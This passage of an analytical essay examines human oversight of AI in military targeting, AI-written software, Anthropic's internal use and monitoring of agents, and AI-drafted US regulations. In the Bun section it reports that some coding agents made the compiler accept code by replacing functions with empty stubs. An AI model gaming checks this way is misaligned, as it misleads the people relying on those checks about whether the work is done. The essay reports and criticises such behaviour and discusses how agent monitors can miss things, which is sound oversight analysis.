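Haste is also why saving staff time does not automatically make targeting safer. Commanders used the hours that Maven saved to attack more targets rather than to examine each one more carefully. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong building but lets a force carry out four times as many strikes, twice as many will hit the wrong building.

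Albergotti compares the public's reaction to Minab with its reaction to driverless-car crashes, where one terrible accident can overshadow a better overall record. Waymo has published figures to support that argument, but nobody has published a comparable rate of civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven. Claims that AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous are therefore untested.

Some targeting experts want more automation. A program could compare every entry in the target database with public maps and send any mismatch to an analyst. The Pentagon announced a project of this kind in June, using AI agents. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions have caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for missed anomalies or false alarms.

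There is a good case for such a check because it can cover every target with little work. If ten of 1,000 records are dangerously out of date, a program that flags nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 gives analysts about 59 sites to examine instead of 1,000. But it misses the tenth outdated record. Once staff know that Maven checks for stale intelligence, they have a real reason to trust targets without a flag, so they may not look at that record again. Some staff at Centcom apparently had this trust before the function existed.

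An automatic check also doesn't stop commanders from ignoring warnings. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders would have bypassed a better flag too. The military could instead have the system block any target whose imagery is older than a set limit until a named analyst has confirmed what is there. That would delay some urgent strikes, and commanders would want the power to waive the rule. A waiver would at least leave a record of who decided to go ahead and why.

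### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice about aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested how future army officers respond to wrong advice, in what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten partly obscured pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each.

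After most answers, the cadet received a second opinion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was right. They also told cadets either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. They compared the results with those of 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

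The main analysis included only the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
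| Did not switch when the advice was correct, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often people followed bad advice, because they include trials in which the advice was correct. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12 and members of the public nearly one time in five. The difference is statistically significant, though the interval for the cadets is wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%.

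Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The numbers do not support this well. Four of the nine versions of the task involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. If about half of the advice was correct, the 44.4% would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's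 own answer.

The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52% is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should correct for some of this. But the surveys were three years apart, at a time when AI tools were spreading quickly. The cadets also came from a single American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it.

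The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the adviser with the better description was no more accurate. An officer who trusts software because the organisation vouches for it is relying on the organisation to have tested it well.

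The experiment also covered only errors of commission, because participants always received advice when they could change their answer. The unnamed officials describe errors of omission at Centcom. Cadets who resist wrong advice on a screen may still accept a target because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

An earlier case shows why the military cannot solve over-reliance by telling people to trust machines less. In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported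 it descending, which sounds more like misreading the machine than distrusting it. On either account, the crew would have done better to rely on the system's data.

In the Iraq war of 2003, by contrast, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly classified both aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews fired. British investigators found that the crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had not been trained to spot false alarms.

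More suspicion of the machine might have saved the airmen, but on the Vincennes it would have made the crew even less likely to believe correct data. Both crews lacked a quick way to check whether the machine was right in the case in front of them. The planners who chose the Minab target had several such ways, and a school, unlike an approaching aircraft, did not force them to decide quickly. They were short of time because of the decision to hit so many targets on the first day.

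### What American policy requires of the person who approves

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive applies to weapons, while Maven is software for choosing targets. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a commander has approved raises few questions under this rule.

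The United States has also promoted a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It asks states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. Such training might have corrected the belief that Maven checked for stale records, but it would not have revealed that this particular record was stale.

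American doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding to strike and for telling military targets from civilian ones. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at Centcom, says that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will always answer for a strike. But a commander who approves hundreds of targets cannot personally investigate each one and has to rely on other people's checks. The doctrine lets the commander decide whether to require target vetting, the most relevant of those checks. Making it compulsory for fixed sites near civilians would slow targeting somewhat at the start of a war, when commanders value speed most.

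## Software written by AI and reviewed by people

Programmers who work on a shared product usually don't change it directly. They propose a change, a colleague reads it, and it is merged into the product once somebody approves it. That puts a human in the loop, which used to be manageable because writing code took much longer than reading it. AI tools can now write code faster than anyone can read it, so reviewers are in a similar position to the commander who has to approve hundreds of targets.

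### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not cap its spending on AI tools, so the results are closer to a best case than to an industry average.

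The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. How much of this increase AI caused is less clear, because developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46% when they compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using the tools gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

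The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of lines each developer changed in a month rose from about 5,200 to 12,500.

### Who read the extra code

The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. AI reviewers handled much of the extra review work.

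| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the shift because the total also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose more slowly than the total, from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment by the end.

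A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully, but reviewers had much more to read by early 2026. At 400 lines an hour, reading one colleague's monthly output would have taken about 13 hours in early 2025 and about 31 hours a year later. Most reviewers also have their own code to write.

Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer. Waiting times across the company rose during 2025 and fell in 2026, but He and colleagues found that the queue for human reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed. The company caught up by having more changes bypass that queue.

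### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. Their share should have risen if weaker review had let through a lot of code that visibly broke the product, so the fall is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

The share of proposed changes that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is hard to interpret because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code.

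Reverts are also a poor guide to faults that take time to appear. A change is reverted only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. A security hole that no attacker has found yet produces no revert, and neither does working code that nobody at the company understands. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer of its faults, which would lower the revert rate.

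Bug fixes are harder to interpret. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix, but also about 5 points more likely to propose a new feature. This suggests more that developers were busier overall than that they were repairing faults introduced by AI.

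A simpler problem with the revert rate is that customers suffer from the total number of faults, not the number per change. Reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4-fold.

None of these figures show what share of errors the AI reviewers caught, or what share was caught by the people who approved without comment. Without those rates, the company cannot calculate how many errors in its own code get past review.

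### Much more code, somewhat more software

Merged changes are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Tools that complete a programmer's line raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, developers with these tools started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

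Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At such a low value, more AI effort achieves little unless people do more too. Economists' standard formula for combining two inputs shows how strong the limit is. With equal weights on AI effort A and human effort H, which is only an illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

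output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises to only about 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it to no more than 1.26. Producing more software than that requires speeding up or removing the human steps, including review.

Even the extra releases may be worth less than they seem, because the researchers found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. People may take time to discover new apps, or they may already have about as many as they want.

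At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from less than $2 per change to about $19. An engineer's time still costs far more, so the tool can easily pay for itself if the changes are useful, but counting merged changes cannot establish whether they are.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

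Some projects now produce so much code so quickly that nobody could read it all before merging it. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

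*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all of Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate it. He set up about 50 automated workflows, which ran for 11 days and at times had 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

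Reading 535,496 lines at 400 an hour would take one person about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. The translation added more than a million lines, so reading the new code would take at least 2,500 hours. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and it would take 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour, to keep up.

Sumner was a human on the loop. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide himself, and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. After that he mostly watched the agents' output. When he found a problem, he changed the instructions rather than the code.

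Two problems show why someone had to watch the agents. Within minutes of starting, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with one another's work, and he had to ban those commands. Later, he wanted the Rust compiler to accept all the code. Some agents achieved this by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepts even though they do nothing.

### What stood in for reading

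Three kinds of check replaced a human reader, and they miss different things.

| Check | What it did for Bun | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | Reported about 16,000 errors for agents to fix | Code that is valid but does the wrong thing |
| Tests | Compared the program's behaviour with about a million expected results | Anything nobody thought to test |
| AI reviewers | Two copies of Claude looked for faults in each change | Faults that both copies overlook |

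The Rust compiler's guarantee of correct memory use also doesn't cover sections that programmers mark as "unsafe". The translation stayed close to the old Zig code, and Sumner planned to reduce its unsafe sections later.

Bun's tests were a good safeguard because people had written them for the old version, in a language that did not depend on Zig, so the agents could run the same tests on the new one. But Bun's history shows that tests can miss faults. The team already ran them with a memory checker on every change and fed the program random inputs around the clock, yet users still got a version with crashes that the team had to fix. The tests would also not catch an old fault that the agents copied if none of them covered it.

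The AI reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious faults, including code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. Sumner does not report how many faults they missed or how many false alarms they raised.

A second reviewer is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. If they are copies of one model and overlook exactly the same faults, together they still miss 30%. Bun's case is probably somewhere in between. A reviewer built on a different company's model might catch more, although models trained on similar code may also miss some of the same faults.

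By 14 May, the new version was passing the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Anthropic put it into Claude Code in June. The programmer Willison (2026) found a Bun version number that had not yet been released publicly in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using the new version. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is encouraging, since a badly broken Bun would have disrupted many people's work within hours. But like a low revert rate, it doesn't rule out rare faults and security holes, which can go unnoticed for months.

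Translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests already existed. A company adding a new feature has no earlier version to compare against and no existing tests for it. If an agent writes both the feature and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

### How far AI developers have gone in their own work

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. People typed only part of the rest, because it also includes lines that other software generated automatically.

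AI can write a large share of the code without raising productivity by as much. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its AI research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

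Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past its engineers and caused failures of the claude.ai website. That is a real gain, but the test did not measure how many of the bugs that people normally catch the AI would miss. The result therefore supports adding an AI reviewer to human review rather than replacing it. Anthropic gives no rate of false alarms.

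Bainbridge's worry about skill loss applies here too. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months, and another who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks are too few to show how common such experiences are.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with nobody in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the two levels that matter most:

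- **AL3, "collaborates".** The AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** The AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so "leads" does not mean that Claude decides what the company should research. The definition also does not require the supervisor to check the work thoroughly.

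Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index from its own Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company's own models made the ratings. A model that overrates AI contributions would inflate the 26%. Overrating is less likely to account for the whole rise between February and August, because the model's standards would have had to change during that time, though a newer model or better record-keeping could account for part of it. People could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

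The company also gave figures for how it supervises its agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Raj reports that a second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Staff can study 50 transcripts closely, but software chooses which ones they see. Anthropic could learn more about what the software overlooks by also giving staff some unflagged transcripts, much as Britain's benefits department mixes low-risk requests for advances with risky ones.

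## AI-drafted regulations at the US Department of Transportation

By December 2025, the US Department of Transportation was planning to have Google's language model Gemini do most of the work of drafting its regulations, which cover aircraft, cars, trains and pipelines. A federal agency has more reason than programmers to catch mistakes beforehand, because it usually has to repeat the whole rulemaking procedure to correct a regulation, while programmers can often undo a faulty software change within minutes.

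### How a federal rule is made

The Administrative Procedure Act sets out the usual steps for making a federal rule, and presidents have added a White House review. An agency normally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule.

| Step | What happens | Judgements about policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | The agency studies a problem and estimates what each solution would cost and achieve | Which solutions to compare, and how to value lives and other benefits |
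| Proposed rule | Staff write the binding text and a preamble that gives the reasons | Whom the rule covers, how strict it is, what it exempts |
| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs examines important drafts | Whether the rule fits the president's aims |
| Public comment | Anyone can object or send evidence | Which objections justify a change |
| Final rule | The agency revises the rule and answers the significant comments, and the White House may review it again | Whether to go ahead, and in what form |
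| Court review | If someone sues, judges check that the rule is lawful and the reasons hold up | Judges mostly leave these to the agency |

Ascher (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that final rules often run to hundreds of pages and that a proposal can attract millions of comments. Ascher is a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact and a critic of the department's plan.

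Even the parts of rulemaking that look like arithmetic depend on judgement. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) explains that the department's analysts put a dollar value on each death a rule would prevent, but also consider benefits they cannot quantify. Officials have to decide how much weight to give those unquantified benefits.

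The same document, which took effect in May 2026, adds a round of public notice for rules that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year. It also tells officials to identify ten existing regulatory burdens to remove for every significant new rule. Some commenters feared that the procedures would delay safety rules. The department replied that any delay would be minimal and that better rules would justify it.

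### The plan to draft rules with Gemini

ProPublica, which obtained notes of a January 2026 meeting and interviewed six staff members, reported that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, put speed ahead of quality. He said the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one: "We want good enough." He wanted a rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. Writing and revising a complex rule can now take months or years.

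The department had demonstrated the idea to more than 100 employees the month before. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which would leave only the justification for the rule.

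An employee also remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into a preamble "word salad". That description is poor, because judges read the preamble to find out why the agency acted.

Three people said the presenter did not seem very concerned that Gemini might produce false information, because staff would be there to catch it. One of them took this to mean that their job would be to proofread. At another event, an official from the department's transit agency predicted that people would eventually just monitor AI systems interacting with one another. That arrangement is closer to what the United Arab Emirates plans for its ministries.

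The department had by then lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office. It was therefore planning to produce more drafts with fewer people to check them. Software companies have the same problem with AI-written code.

The plan may have been less advanced than Zerzan suggested. He called the department the first agency "fully enabled" to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be a leader, and one of the officials ProPublica interviewed called that claim marketing. Three months earlier, the department's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) had acknowledged a gap in the technical capabilities needed to use AI on a large scale.

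### What has happened since

One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. It is not publicly known whether that rule was later published, or whether Gemini wrote any rule the department has issued since. Lawyers disagree about how much an agency must disclose about its use of AI, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that no AI-written rule has been issued.

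The department's public list of its AI uses, now called the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), offers limited help. Its catalogue entry shows an update in October 2026 but gives the period covered as October to mid-November 2025, before the demonstration.

An AI policy from the Department of Transportation (2026), dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. This at least rules out publishing Gemini's work unread. But the policy does not define validation or specify how much time the employee must have, and the word "final" may exclude proposed rules, the kind of document the department showed Gemini drafting. The posted copy still has a placeholder effective date, "JULY XX, 2026".

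The best-known lawsuit concerns the Department of Education, which the National Student Legal Defense Network sued in October 2025 to find out how far it had used AI in rulemaking. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites the network's claim that the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer public comments. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the case arose from unanswered requests for records. A win for the network would therefore bring disclosure but would not settle whether an agency may let AI write a rule.

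### What a faster draft is worth

People also die when safety rules are delayed. Suppose a rule on truck brakes would prevent 20 deaths a year. If Gemini helps the department finish it six months sooner, 10 more people live. If a court throws the rule out because of a mistake in the draft, and replacing it takes two more years, 40 more people die. On these invented figures, using Gemini is worthwhile as long as it raises the risk of losing in court by less than 25 percentage points, which leaves a lot of room for error.

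Six months is optimistic, though. Gemini does not shorten the White House review or the public comment period, and staff still have to read its drafts. If it brings the rule forward by only one month, the acceptable extra risk falls to about four percentage points. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that no court notices, such as a braking distance that is slightly too long, and these can kill people too.

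Even if Gemini did 80% to 90% of the writing, as promised, it would save a smaller share of the total staff time on a rule. For example, if writing takes 30% of that time and Gemini does 85% of it, the total falls by about a quarter, not counting the time needed to check the result. Economists found the same pattern in software, where a huge increase in code produced a much smaller increase in releases.

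The case for using Gemini as an assistant is stronger. Some researchers ProPublica consulted thought it could save time with plenty of supervision. In a second essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) agrees that language models can review research, explain competing views, look for weaknesses in a proposal and improve its prose. He compares them to junior employees, whose work a manager has to check.

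Under Ascher's test, a task is suitable if checking the output takes clearly less effort than doing the work. A lawyer can read one court decision and see whether Gemini has described it correctly, but checking a claim that a rule is consistent with every relevant decision would mean doing the research again. Skerry goes further and argues that verifying AI-assisted evidence for a rule, and looking for what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts assemble it. She offers no timings, and she is probably wrong about routine passages but may well be right about omissions.

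### What the first draft settles

An AI can make the most important decision in a regulation even when every sentence of its draft is accurate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the department is considering a new braking device for trucks and values each death prevented at $13 million.

| Option | Cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Value of those lives | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
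| Voluntary standard | $20 million | 4 | $52 million | $32 million |
| Required on new trucks | $200 million | 20 | $260 million | $60 million |
| Required on all trucks | $600 million | 50 | $650 million | $50 million |

If Gemini compares only the first two options, it will recommend requiring the device on new trucks, and a proofreader could check every number and find nothing wrong. But the third option, requiring it on all trucks, would prevent 30 more deaths for an extra $400 million, or about $13.3 million per death prevented. That is close enough to the $13 million threshold that counting injuries could make it the better choice. Officials should debate this, but they can do so only if someone thinks of that option.

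People leave out options too, and agencies have their own habits and blind spots. But rule writers who work through the analysis themselves have many chances to notice that something is missing. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

The person who writes the prompt also influences the reasons the model gives. A language model's answers tend to follow the premises in the prompt, so an official who asks for a proposal to repeal a rule will probably get a fluent case for repealing it. Ascher recommends asking the model for objections before it reaches a conclusion, putting the same question to it several times, and showing the prompts to whoever reviews the answer. Differences between the repeated answers are a useful warning, though agreement is less reassuring because one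 model can overlook the same option every time.

Skerry argues that AI cannot make the value judgements in a rule because it has no morals or experience of its own. Even if a model could weigh lives against costs as wisely as any official, there would still be an objection to leaving these judgements to Gemini. Congress gave the decision to the department, and an employee who only proofreads the draft has not made that decision.

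### Whether a court would accept the reasons

American courts require what lawyers call reasoned decision-making. An agency has to consider the relevant factors and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. Under a Supreme Court test that Ascher quotes, a rule is unlawful if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
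- explained its decision in a way that contradicts the evidence; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

An invented study or a misread statute in an AI-written preamble would be easy for opponents to attack. Better models make fewer such errors, and checking citations carefully can catch many of them. The missing option in the truck example is harder to catch and could still make the rule fail the second test.

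Ascher also thinks an agency may break the law by rubber-stamping a draft, even one without errors, because officials are legally expected to consider the issues themselves. He calls this argument reasonable but untested. Such a violation would be difficult to prove. According to *FAR from the APA*, an article on the Yale law blog Notice & Comment, courts are reluctant to probe officials' minds and look at the decision-making process instead. A long, careful preamble used to be decent evidence of that process because nobody could write one without studying the subject, but Gemini can now produce one in minutes.

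Opponents would therefore want to see what officials asked Gemini and what they changed. Under the department's AI policy, prompts and outputs are deleted after seven days unless staff transfer them to its official records, but lawsuits over a rule usually start months after staff draft it. The department could preserve much better evidence for itself and its critics by filing the prompts and successive drafts of every rule.

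Others object that nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Lauren McFerran, who runs a technology institute for the trade union federation AFL-CIO, says in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that this could be a problem for judges. The problem is serious when an agency relies on a model's prediction, such as the number of crashes a device would prevent, but it matters less for a written argument, which a judge can examine directly and officials can adopt as their own if they have tested it.

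### The proposal to eliminate half of federal rules

The transportation plan followed a more ambitious one. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led. DOGE proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and promised to save "93% of Man Hours", according to Notice & Comment. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* puts the total at nearly 200,000 rules.

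Eliminating 100,000 rules in the remaining six months would have required finishing about 800 every working day. If a repeal now takes officials 1,000 hours, a 93% reduction would leave 70 hours to decide whether the rule is still useful, check the draft and respond to the public. The deadline passed, and speakers at the July 2026 panel that Government Executive covered were still discussing large-scale AI-driven deregulation as a possibility.

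Christopher Sweet, a third-year economics student, created SweetREX for DOGE, a tool that runs mainly on Gemini. According to Skerry's *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, it was supposed to pick out rules to repeal, write the proposals, analyse the comments and draft the final rules, with human approval at each agency's discretion.

Accounts conflict on how much agencies used the tool. The Notice & Comment article says that DOGE used it to review more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations and, reportedly, to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Skerry says it is unclear whether the tool was in use at all, and that the housing department has not commented. Both accounts come from organisations that campaign for stronger regulation.

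According to the same article, officials treated SweetREX's recommendations as correct unless staff justified their disagreement in writing. This would be a serious flaw, because disagreeing would take more work than agreeing. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer AI outputs when each rejection meant extra work. An agency could correct the imbalance by asking staff for a written reason whether they agree or disagree, although that would use up some of the time saved.

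A tool for finding obsolete rules is a reasonable idea in itself. Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in their essay that people in Ireland carried out a nonpartisan clean-up of old laws, and that AI is well suited to this kind of language analysis. But starting from a target of 50% fixes the result before any rule has been reviewed. Whether half the rules should go depends on what they cost and whom they protect, which DOGE could not have known in advance.

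### Sorting public comments

Public comments are one of the best chances to catch a bad draft, because manufacturers, safety groups and engineers often know more about a subject than the agency does. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the administration has narrowed this check by using exceptions in the law, asking courts to intervene and working with Congress. Agencies are also using AI to handle the comments they receive.

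The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their tone, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation quoted by Government Executive, says contractors used to do this with photocopies and scissors, and he thinks software now does it quickly and rather well.

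Sorting comments is easier to test than drafting because people can sort the same comments and compare the results. Britain's government reported in 2025 that its tool, Consult, had produced nearly the same results as officials on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. That is encouraging evidence that such a tool can summarize what the public thinks. But American agencies must also answer every significant comment, and close agreement on the main themes does not show that a tool can find all of those comments.

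Suppose 10,000 people comment on a rule and 20 of them raise an important objection that nobody at the agency had considered. If the software misses five of the 20 and sorts everything else correctly, it is 99.95% accurate but has missed a quarter of the important new objections. Checking a random sample of 500 comments would probably not reveal this, since the sample would contain only about one of the 20.

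Ascher suggests two better tests. An agency could run the software on the comments from an old rule and see whether it finds the ones that officials judged significant at the time. It could also compare the software's summary of new comments with those that staff have independently picked out as important. The first test takes less work, but the old final rules are public, so a language model may have learned the answers in training. The second avoids this problem but requires experts to read many comments themselves.

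Even accurate sorting of comments can do harm if officials use it to decide whom to ignore. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say in under 120 characters whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes, which the administration wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns in the Government Executive article that officials could similarly discard comments mentioning race or gender. Agencies generally publish the comments they receive, so outsiders can sort them again and look for unanswered objections. However, outsiders cannot retrace how AI produced a draft once the department has deleted the prompts.

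## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government on AI agents

On 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The government wants these agents to carry out the work and make some of the decisions, which goes further than the US Department of Transportation's plan to have a language model draft rules for officials to issue.

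The UAE government expects lower costs, higher productivity and faster services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The announcement gave no figures for current costs or waiting times, so there is no published baseline for judging whether the plan works.

### What the agents will do and who will supervise them

In May, the cabinet approved the first services to move. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* lists four categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It names no individual services, and the categories could include almost anything a government does for people.

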